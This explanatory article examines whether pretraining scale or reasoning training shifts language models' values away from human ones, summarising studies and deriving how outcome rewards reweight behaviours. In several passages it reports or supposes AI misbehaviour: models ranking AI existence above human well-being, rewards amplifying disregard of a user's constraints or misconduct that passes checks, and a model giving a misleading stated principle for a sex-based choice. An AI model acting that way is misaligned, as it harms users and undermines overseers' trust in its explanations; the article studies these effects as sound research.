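# Does model size or reasoning training move language models away from humanlike values?

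## What are the two suspected causes, and what counts as a drift in values?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. People ask these models many questions that have no purely factual answer, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants or whether to speak up when a manager praises the wrong person. A model's answers favour some outcomes and principles over others, and in that sense they express values. Researchers can compare these answers with people's.

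In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for 106 models. They placed the models and about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, in a ten-dimensional space where each dimension is a basic value, such as power, tradition or benevolence. The models they class as closed-source were on average 0.98 units from the human mean, compared with 0.75 for smaller open models. The average distance between humans was 0.53. These results suggest that more capable models have less humanlike values.

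Any drift could come from the models' size or from their training in reasoning. The closed models are mostly larger, but several have also been trained in reasoning, so an average over finished products cannot separate the two causes. The individual figures don't line up neatly with size either. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early chat model, is further from people (1.08) than GPT-5 (0.97). Claude Opus 4.6 (0.61) is closer than GLM-4-9B (1.15), an open model with only nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.

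### How developers train a model

Developers train a language model in stages, using different data at each stage. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for every stage.

In pretraining, the first stage, a training program feeds the model text and adjusts its parameters so that the actual next token, a word or part of a word, becomes more probable. "Pretraining scale" means the number of parameters and the amount of this text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, pretraining and the two shorter stages after it took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the reasoning model. One of the shorter stages, midtraining, deliberately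 mixes in instructions and written-out reasoning, so the model has already been trained on examples of the behaviour that later stages teach.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict text, but the text now consists of chosen answers to instructions. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Olmo 3's conversational version was trained on about 2.2 million such examples, some of which came from OpenAI's models. At this stage, the model is therefore learning partly to imitate the output of other models.

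Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The preferences can come from people, but some of those for Olmo 3's conversational version came from a GPT model used as a judge.

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, usually abbreviated RLVR, the model writes its own attempts instead of imitating a given answer. A program checks the final result, such as whether a number matches or code passes its tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, whatever reasoning led to them. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this, samples several answers to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Emma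 Jordan, a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, contrasts this with older reward training, saying that readers' preferences are subjective and so make an imperfect target. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning mixes the two kinds of reward to some extent, because it also covers general chat, where a program often cannot check the answer.

The order of training stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists checkpoints from OLMo 2, where reinforcement learning came last, and Apertus 1.5, where it came before DPO and a final alignment stage.

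### Base, chat and reasoning models

Different routes through these stages lead to different kinds of model.

- A base model has learned only to predict text and has had no training as an assistant. Olmo 3 Base is one. Its reply to a question may be an answer or simply more questions of the same sort.
- A chat model is a base model with further training to follow instructions and converse, but without special training in long reasoning. Olmo 3 Instruct, which gives short and direct replies, fills this role in its family.
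- A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, because its training taught it to. Olmo 3 Think and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are examples.
- Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, often including its reasoning. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models in this way. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the Qwen-based ones learned from about 800,000 samples curated with R1 and had no reinforcement learning run of their own.
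- A thinking switch is a setting that makes one and the same model reason, or not, before it answers. Qwen3-8B, one of the models in *Beyond SFT* (2025), has one. Researchers can also improvise a switch: *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* describes how to stop Olmo 3 Think from reasoning by starting its reply with an empty reasoning section. The weights stay as they were.

Models labelled "instruct" or "reasoning" have often been trained with a mix of methods. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) notes that Olmo 3 Instruct and Olmo 3 Think share an SFT stage on reasoning examples, and that both later go through RLVR. A difference between them therefore doesn't measure the effect of reasoning training as such. DeepSeek-R1's training was even more mixed. Its forerunner, R1-Zero, skipped SFT, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that fixed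 rules rewarded it only for correct answers and proper format. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how R1 was trained to fix this, with SFT on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, reinforcement learning, another round of SFT that included ordinary writing tasks, and a last round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. If R1's moral judgements differ from those of its base model, any of these steps could be responsible. Models such as R1-Zero and the Olmo 3 RL-Zero series, which apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, come closer to isolating the effect of the rewards.

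### The rival explanations

According to the imitation hypothesis, a model that predicts human writing well must in effect imitate the people who wrote it, including their values. More parameters and more text make the imitation more accurate, so increasing size alone should keep the model's values humanlike. Training with rewards for correct answers then moves those values away from human ones, because the reward depends only on the result, not on whether a person would have thought that way.

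A blog post, *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, illustrates the idea with three imaginary writers: rude Larry, careful Bob, and Alice, who is clever and honest. A model that trains on all three learns to predict each of them. SFT on helpful answers makes Larry's manner rarer without deleting it. Strong reinforcement learning, on this account, favours whatever earns reward, even if none of the three would do it. The post's main evidence is that written reasoning becomes less readable and less faithful under enough reward pressure, and R1-Zero fits the claim about readability. This is weak evidence about values, though, because a model could work through a proof in a jumble of English and Chinese and still give ordinary answers about promises or theft. The post also doesn't say how much reinforcement learning it takes before the picture of Larry, Bob and Alice stops being useful.

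The scale hypothesis places the change earlier, with size itself producing coherent preferences that need not match any person's. Its best-known defence is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers drew up 500 outcomes, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. The larger models' choices were more coherent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Some of the resulting rankings alarmingly placed the existence of AI systems above human well-being. The researchers suggest that such preferences may neither purely mirror the training data nor follow simple rewards.

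Coherence alone doesn't show that scale moves a model's values away from people's, since a person with settled opinions would also rank outcomes without many cycles. The scale hypothesis also needs evidence that the content of the ranking is foreign to people and that size is the cause, because the 23 models also differ in how their developers trained them. Testing a large chat model without reasoning training would help distinguish the two hypotheses. Its values should be further from people's than those of a small chat model with the same later training if scale is the cause, but no further if imitation keeps values humanlike.

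What the training examples and rewards contain may also matter more than either cause. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same three-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on two public datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations with a chatbot, and 72% of the answers they sampled from it on value-laden topics were neutral. Alpaca consists of synthetic instructions and answers, and 67% of the sampled answers took a supportive stance. Neither dataset is meant to teach a view on immigration, but after training on WildChat, the share of the model's answers about immigration that were neutral rose by 38 percentage points. After training on Alpaca, the neutral share rose by one point and the supportive share by 15.

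Results from other developers' models support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues found that instruction tuning moved Qwen models almost directly towards the human reference point but moved early Llama models in a quite different direction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only SFT to pretrained Gemini models and got safety test scores remarkably close to those of the finished products, though the team does not extend this finding to other model families. In a later update, the same team gave Gemini 3 Flash chosen traits by training it on documents that describe Gemini as having them and then on conversations that display them. The evidence that training content matters is good, but the evidence that rewards for correct answers do not matter is weaker, because Bhatia and colleagues tested SFT and preference optimisation but not RLVR.

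### Measuring a drift, and judging it

Value drift is a change, between two models or two checkpoints, in the choices and judgements that express values. Bhatia and colleagues put a number on it. They assembled 550 questions on 11 topics, sampled five answers to each, and used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that an answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. (Two of the researchers checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.) Averaging over all answers on a topic T gives the model's value on that topic, v(T), a set of three probabilities. The drift magnitude for a stance s between an earlier checkpoint t and a later one t′ is the difference

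M = v<sub>t′</sub>(T)<sub>s</sub> − v<sub>t</sub>(T)<sub>s</sub>

so the rise in neutral answers after WildChat is M = 0.38. They also record the drift time, the fraction of training steps that pass before the probability comes close to its highest or lowest point. For that rise it was 0.09, which means that most of the change came in the first tenth of SFT.

A researcher can tell from the magnitude that a model has moved and on which stance. Whether it moved closer to people's values, or improved, depends on the standard used, and three are common.

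"Humanlike" refers to closeness to human answers. Zhang and colleagues measure this as distance from survey respondents. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) measures it in games, including the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. People in published studies cooperate in 20% to 50% of cases. Every model tested was either far more cooperative than that or entirely uncooperative, and both count as unlike humans by this measure.

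Value consistency is the degree to which a model's choices fit together across wordings, comparisons and related cases. One measure of it is the count of preference cycles in *Utility Engineering*. A model can become more consistent without its values becoming more humanlike. Zhang and colleagues found that instruction tuning reliably makes a model's answers less spread out, but does not necessarily bring them closer to the human average.

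Conformity to a norm compares the model with a rule, such as "do not deceive", which people may break too. Experiments on lying show how this measure can differ from similarity to people and from consistency. Typically, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives more money for a higher report. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 experimental studies and concluded that people lie "surprisingly little", because on average participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. A model that never lied in this experiment would give up all of the gain, which would make it more honest than people and therefore less humanlike. A model that always reported the highest number would break the norm but be just as consistent as the truthful one.

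*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in real models. The models were given dilemmas in which honesty has a downside, such as losing a pay rise for admitting that a colleague did the work. They recommended the honest option more often when they reasoned first. According to psychological studies it cites, people tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate. Reasoning therefore moved the models closer to the norm of honesty, which is the opposite of the effect those studies report in people.

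### What an answer in a test can show

In all of these measurements, researchers infer values from a model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish stated preferences, which are found by asking, from revealed preferences, which are found by observing actual choices, and they rely mainly on asking. They required the models to reply with only "A" or "B". Because the position of an option can sway the reply, they asked every question in both orders and combined the results.

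A model's explanation of one choice can help predict its other choices, but it can also mislead. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well other models could predict a model's answer to a slightly altered question, with and without its explanation for the original answer. Seeing the explanation closed 11% to 37% of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without it and perfect accuracy. But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every predictor about the altered case. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Someone who saw only the first answer would have thought the model had a rule against intervening, but the two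 answers together suggest that it chose based on the victims' sex.

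## Why might imitation keep values humanlike and rewards for right answers change them?

The imitation hypothesis depends on what pretraining favours. For a text of T tokens, x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>T</sub>, the training program computes the next-word loss:

L = −(1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> log p(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is low when p is high, and very large when the model gave almost all the probability to other tokens. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss.

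Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, split this kind of loss into two parts. They do so for SFT, but the identity holds for any training on fixed text:

average loss = KL(text ‖ model) + entropy of the text

The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies, and it is zero when the two match. A model can therefore lower its loss only by more closely matching how often people write each continuation.

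Suppose many people ask advice columns whether to reveal a friend's secret, and 70% of the replies say to keep it while 30% say to tell. A model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 (using natural logarithms). A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 1.39, because it assigns too little probability to the minority answer. A low loss therefore requires the model's probabilities to reflect how much the replies disagree. They must also reflect who is writing. If earlier paragraphs show that the columnist is a strict moralist, the best prediction changes, and a model that doesn't use that information has a higher loss.

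This supports the imitation hypothesis, because a lower loss means a better model of the many people who wrote the text. Adopting a value that none of them expressed would not lower the loss.

However, a model that predicts people well does not necessarily act like a person. If researchers asked it about the secret ten times, it would advise keeping the secret in about seven answers and telling it in about three. That matches the columnists as a group, but most individual columnists would give the same advice every time. What people write also differs from what they do, and the loss measures only how well the model predicts the writing. Later training makes the model speak as an AI assistant, a character that hardly appears in older text, so it has little human behaviour to match.

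A model that learns to predict people well also gains abilities that developers can use for something other than imitation. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models (5 million to 1 billion parameters) on records of chess games between people of widely varying strength. For a fixed amount of computing, the mix of model size and data that best predicted human moves was also close to the best mix for solving chess puzzles. The models had learned to predict human moves, including mistakes, and could then be trained further to win.

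### How a reward for correct answers changes the probabilities

In RLVR, the model is scored on its own answers. A common form of the objective, which Chen and colleagues write out, is

J = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π<sub>0</sub>)

where x is the question, y an answer sampled from the model, and r the reward: 1 if the checking program accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. π<sub>0</sub> is the model at the start of this training and π is the model as it changes. The first term favours correct answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β sets its strength.

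The best possible π has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π<sub>0</sub>(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The new probability of an answer is its old probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. This is the optimum because J equals −β · KL(π ‖ π*) plus a term that doesn't depend on π. J is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π and π* are the same.

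*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the formula as Bayesian inference, the standard way to revise a belief given new evidence. The starting model is the prior belief, and the reward serves as the evidence. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update. On this reading, a base model trained with RLVR still predicts human text, but its predictions have been revised on the assumption that the answer is correct.

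Humanlike values can still change a lot, as an invented example shows. A student asks for the solution to a maths problem without using calculus. The checking program looks only at the final number, so an answer can be correct or wrong whether or not it follows the student's constraint. With β = 0.5, the probability of each correct answer is multiplied by exp(2), about 7.4, before rescaling. The table shows the result for two models that start with different habits.

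| Kind of answer | Model A, before | Model A, after | Model B, before | Model B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the constraint, correct | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Ignores the constraint, correct | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Keeps the constraint, wrong | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Ignores the constraint, wrong | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| **Ignores the constraint, total** | **0.30** | **0.32** | **0.30** | **0.54** |

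Both models start out correct 30% of the time and end up correct 76% of the time. Both also start out ignoring the student's wish 30% of the time. That rate hardly changes for Model A, while Model B ends up ignoring the student's wish more than half the time.

The results differ because the trait correlates more strongly with success in Model B. Training moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones without changing the share of each group that ignores the constraint. In Model A, that share is a third of correct answers and two-sevenths of wrong ones, so it makes little difference which group grows. In Model B, the shares are two-thirds and one-seventh. On the trained tasks, an unrewarded trait therefore shifts to the extent that it correlates with success. This includes misconduct whenever it helps an answer pass the check.

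Something like this happens in real training, though with a trait that has little to do with values. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the reasoning models from which they were trained. Developers cap the length of an answer during training, and an answer that exceeds the cap gets no reward even if its reasoning is sound. Brevity itself is not rewarded, but models that had often hit the cap learned to finish within it. At tight limits (4,000 and 8,000 tokens), finishing in time accounted for 82% of the change in scores. When Yang trained an eight-billion-parameter model in a small run, expressions of hesitation such as "wait" and "actually" fell by half. Accuracy did not change on the problems that the model finished both before and after training, so the hesitation had probably made answers longer without improving them.

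### What is missing from the formula

The formula treats each question separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update that makes a maths answer more likely can also alter its reply to someone who asks for advice about a friend. Whether the student's case carries over to other requests depends on whether the model has in effect learned to avoid awkward constraints in maths or to take users' wishes less seriously. The formula doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities, so telling them apart requires tests on unrelated questions.

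The formula also describes the result of perfect optimisation, which real training never reaches. Training cannot reward a good answer if the model never samples it.

Many developers now leave out the KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues removed it from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning so that updates would be less restricted, and report that removing it caused neither over-optimisation nor unstable training. The developers of *Magistral* (2025), another reasoning model, dropped it because under GRPO the model "diverges substantially regardless" and because keeping a second copy of the model for comparison takes computing power.

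Without a penalty, every distribution that contains only correct answers scores equally well. A model could get full marks whether it always ignored the student or never did. But which of these distributions training produces may not be arbitrary. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove for a simplified setting that reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges on the fully correct distribution closest to the starting model in KL divergence. In the simplest case, this is the same as sampling from the starting model and discarding the wrong answers. Model A would then ignore the constraint a third of the time and Model B two-thirds of the time. The models' starting habits therefore still matter, but nothing limits their effect.

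*Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that stopping training early acts as an implicit KL penalty, and that adding an explicit one often has little effect by comparison. So training without an explicit penalty doesn't by itself show that the model moved far from the original model. Measuring the distance directly gives better evidence.

### Does imitating another model's reasoning change more?

The main reply to the worry about rewards is that the alternative may be worse. Developers can also train a reasoning model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning written by a stronger model, but several studies have found that this disturbs a model more than reinforcement learning on the model's own samples does.

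Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared SFT and reinforcement learning fairly directly by training Qwen3-14B-Base with each method on about 47,000 maths problems. For SFT, they had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write solutions and kept only those with the correct final answer. They trained one model on solutions from Qwen3-32B's thinking mode and another on solutions from its non-thinking mode. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded only correct answers. They then tested all the models on maths, on other reasoning tasks such as coding and science, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

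| Model | Maths | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT, thinking solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT, non-thinking solutions | 32.3 | 45.2 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The figures are average accuracy in per cent. Huan and colleagues report 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0. Both kinds of training improved maths, but SFT sharply lowered the non-reasoning scores, while reinforcement learning raised them. Some SFT scores are very low, such as 1.7% on a test of conversational questions, so answers in an unexpected format may explain part of the fall.

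The researchers also measured how far training had moved the models' token probabilities from the base model's. On maths problems, the KL divergence was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after SFT on non-thinking solutions. On a test of instruction following, it was 0.019 and 0.283, a fifteenfold difference. One prompt asked for an email telling a boss that the writer is quitting. The reply from the model trained by reinforcement learning contained 14 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently, including "formally". An SFT model's reply contained 158, including "Hmm" and several instances of "Wait", which were habits carried over from maths.

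These results count against the idea that a reward for correct answers must move a model far from human text. They also show that training on maths alone affects how a model handles unrelated requests, though only slightly with reinforcement learning. But Huan and colleagues measured skills and token probabilities, not values, and one trait can change a lot even when the KL divergence is small. In the worked example, the divergence between the old and new probabilities is 0.45 for both Model A and Model B, although one became barely more likely to ignore the student and the other became much more likely to do so.

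#### Why reinforcement learning may disturb a model less

Chen and colleagues looked for the cause by training Llama and Qwen chat models of up to eight billion parameters on one task each and measuring how much worse they became at others, including two safety tests. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on an arithmetic puzzle, SFT on a larger model's answers raised accuracy on the puzzle by 25.5 points and lowered accuracy on the other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised accuracy on the puzzle by 60.4 points and left accuracy on the other tasks almost unchanged.

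GRPO caused little forgetting because it trains on on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model as it currently is. The KL penalty wasn't the reason, since GRPO without it caused about as little forgetting in every case except Llama models trained to follow instructions. SFT on samples from the model's initial state still caused severe forgetting, but drawing new samples from the current model at the start of each pass through the data removed most of it.

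Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In their experiments, the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. The fit was very close in a toy problem with images of digits (R² = 0.96) and looser in language models (0.71). In the toy problem they could also calculate which correct labels were closest to the starting model, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The harm from SFT therefore comes from examples that are far from what the model would have written. Chen and colleagues agree that on-policy data matters, but in their own experiments the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold.

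A later study questions whether on-policy data is the cause. Comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning change several things at once, including the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied the learning rate and the source of the training text separately in distillation. A small student model learned to match a larger teacher's token probabilities on text written by either the teacher or the student. At the lower learning rate, average performance on unrelated tasks changed by at most 1.3 points, but at a rate five times higher it fell by 11 to 14 points. Who wrote the text made little difference by comparison.

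This doesn't overturn the earlier results, because distillation guides the student in detail on every token, whereas RLVR gives one reward for a whole answer. But it does suggest that part of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from gentler updates, which SFT could use too. Chen and colleagues had found that a lower learning rate for SFT reduced forgetting but also held back progress on the target task. In the distillation experiments, one of the two ways of matching the teacher avoided this problem.

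"Reasoning training" therefore covers procedures that may affect values quite differently. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's outputs has learned to write as R1 does, and it could pick up R1's judgements along with its methods. A model trained with RLVR on its own samples has no other model to imitate, so whatever it comes to favour must start from something it already wrote at least occasionally.

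### Does RLVR only sharpen what a model can already do?

How reassuring this is depends on what RLVR adds, which is disputed. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it adds no new reasoning and only makes the model more likely to use its best existing approaches, which has become known as sharpening. Their evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The models trained by RLVR did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts.

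A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the base model had solved in a set of school maths questions. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They also found that base models already gave reasonable probability to the solutions that the RLVR models wrote. Distilled models, by contrast, could solve problems beyond their original range.

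Two later studies mostly agree. Yang counted a problem as new if the starting model had finished eight attempts and got every one wrong. By this definition, the share of problems that only the trained model could solve exceeded the share that only the starting model could solve by at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through 13 checkpoints of RLVR. Its success at the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They also planted mistakes in its arithmetic and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at every checkpoint, which suggests that the model's representation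 of an error had not changed. However, the study covered one small model on one kind of task. Yue and colleagues' findings would also lead one to expect the model to solve a narrower range of problems after training, but with 256 attempts it solved slightly more at the end than at the beginning.

Other researchers have found signs that training can add something the base model lacked. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the narrower range to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. During training, the model did learn to solve some problems that its base could not. When the researchers trained only on problems where every sampled attempt had failed at first, the model overtook its base at 256 attempts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features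 linked to reasoning that were undetectable at the first few checkpoints and clearly present at the end. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training narrows a model's range and prolonged training widens it, which would make both sides right about different periods.

The chess experiments show both effects in the same models. Shen and colleagues compared the probability of each move before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

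The difference between sharpening and discovery matters less for values than it seems to, because sharpening alone can make a rare trait common. Suppose that only one answer in 10,000 is correct, and that all of these correct answers share some odd trait, such as contempt for the person asking. With a weak penalty of β = 0.1, the formula multiplies their probability by about 22,000 before rescaling, so they end up as 69% of all answers, even though the model has technically learned nothing new. This extreme case would develop slowly in practice, because only about one in 1,250 groups of eight samples would contain such an answer. But it shows why a base model's ability to write something is a poor guide to how often a trained model will write it. A trait such as contempt can come from human text, which contains plenty of it, and still appear in the trained model at a rate unlike that of any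 human population.

Studies of pass@k also can't show at what point reinforcement learning goes beyond the human characters imagined in *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, because these studies count correct answers and ignore how the model gives them.

Pretraining also affects how much reinforcement learning achieves. In Shen and colleagues' chess models, the same increase in computing power for reinforcement learning brought a larger improvement when the model had more pretraining. They saw the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. If values behave as skills do here, the effect of a reward will depend on the model's size, and a reward that barely changes a small model could change a large one considerably.

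## How can the effects of size and reasoning training be told apart?

To find out whether reasoning training changes a large model's values more than a small one's, researchers have to vary size and training separately. Comparing released flagship models doesn't do this, because a new flagship usually differs from the last in parameter count, pretraining text, supervised fine-tuning examples, preference data, reinforcement learning and how long it reasons before answering. If the newer model's answers are less humanlike, any of these differences could be the cause.

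Size and reinforcement learning may also increase together because that is an efficient way to use computing power. Shen and colleagues used their chess models to estimate how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning grew with the total amount, from about 20% when the best model size was 50 million parameters to 28% when it was 680 million. If the same holds for language models, developers who use computing efficiently will give their largest models the most reinforcement learning.

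Comparing models that look matched can also be misleading. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared chat models with reasoning models made by SFT, GRPO or distillation, and measured how far some of the reasoning models were from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. On prompts that tend to draw toxic replies, the KL divergence was 346 for DeepScaleR, the paper's example of GRPO, and 357 for a distilled R1 model. But DeepScaleR's developers started from that distilled model, which DeepSeek had built on a maths version of Qwen2.5. The 346 therefore combines the effects of a different base model, distillation and reinforcement learning. Since the distilled model was already about as far away, reinforcement learning probably added little to the distance.

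### Which designs isolate which cause?

Researchers have six better options. The table ranks them from the weakest to the strongest evidence about what reasoning training does at different sizes.

| Design | What it isolates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Regression across many models | An average link between values and size or reasoning training | Differences that developers don't disclose |
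| Size ladder within one family | Size, if all sizes had the same data and later training | The effect of reasoning training |
| Thinking switch | Reasoning at the time of answering | What training did to the weights |
| Matched pair | One training step, at one size | Whether the effect changes with size |
| Successive checkpoints | What each stage added to the previous ones | Whether a stage would act differently in another order |
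| Fresh reinforcement learning runs at several sizes | The effect of the reward, and how it varies with size | Other model families and other rewards |

#### Regressions and size ladders

In a regression, a researcher collects scores for many released models and fits an equation such as

score = a + b · log(size) + c · R + d · R · log(size)

where R is 1 for a reasoning model and 0 for any other. The number b is the effect of size among models without reasoning training, and d is how much that effect differs among reasoning models. The method can adjust only for what developers disclose, and many of them keep even the parameter count secret. R also puts DeepSeek-R1 in the same class as its distilled versions, so c and d would mix the effect of rewards with the effect of imitating another model.

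Comparing models of different sizes from the same developer avoids some of these differences. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested Qwen3 on harmful requests at four sizes. With thinking off, 47.1% of answers were unsafe at 0.6 billion parameters, 31.7% at 1.7 billion, 16.4% at 4 billion and 18.3% at 8 billion. But the researchers ran the two larger models in a compressed four-bit form and the two smaller ones at full precision, so the drop between 1.7 and 4 billion may not be due to size alone.

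#### The thinking switch

Switching thinking on or off leaves the weights unchanged, so it is a good test of what reasoning does while the model answers. In the same Qwen3 models, turning thinking on raised the unsafe rate by 5.7, 9.1, 2.5 and 1.7 points, from the smallest model to the largest. *SafeRBench* (2025) found a different pattern in this family, with thinking increasing risk at 0.6 billion parameters, reducing it at middle sizes and increasing it again at 235 billion. The largest model also has a different architecture, in which only part of the network is active for each token. The effect of thinking therefore seems to depend on the model and perhaps on the test, and it is often small. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that 70% to 97% of decisions to comply or refuse stayed the same.

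Switching reasoning on and off can't show what reasoning training did, because both settings use weights that have already been through it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that testing only with reasoning on can also hide a large effect of training. Kaplan fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and another on correct advice only. He then tested whether they would turn down resources and powers that their tasks didn't need. With reasoning on, the copy trained on harmful advice did so 1.2 points less often than the other, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on bad advice, so it is no evidence about the effects of rewarding correct answers.

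A reasoning model with thinking switched off is also not equivalent to a chat model, because reasoning training changes its answers in that setting too, at least in maths. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, found that Qwen3-8B still reasoned in its visible answers when thinking was off. On one maths test, its answers contained 646 words such as "wait" and "hmm", while those of an ordinary chat model contained none. The researchers then trained three copies of one base model, one on direct answers, one on long reasoning and one on a mixture of the two. With thinking off, the mixed copy got 77% of the maths problems right in answers averaging 2,971 tokens, compared with 53% in 430 tokens for the copy trained only on direct answers.

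Some models don't allow reasoning to be turned on and off. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) leaves OLMo 3.1 out of its comparison because the Think and Instruct versions have separate weights. Where reasoning can be turned on and off, as in a study of GPT-5.4's preferences, the comparison shows only the effect of reasoning at the time of answering, not the effect of reasoning training.

#### Matched pairs and checkpoints

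Researchers can measure the effect of training by comparing models trained differently from the same base model. Huan and colleagues, for example, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning by applying each to the same base model, using the same maths problems. Researchers who compare released models first have to check how each one was trained, because some reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's distilled ones, were not themselves trained with reinforcement learning.

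Comparing successive checkpoints extends this to a whole sequence of stages, as in several studies of Olmo 3. But each stage starts from the model produced by the previous one, so one sequence can't show whether a stage would have had the same effect at a different point in training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* by training base models along five paths: SFT alone, and SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. The training data contained survey answers typical of two social groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in varying proportions. The models exaggerated whichever group's view was more common in the data. This exaggeration was weakest when DPO came before GRPO.

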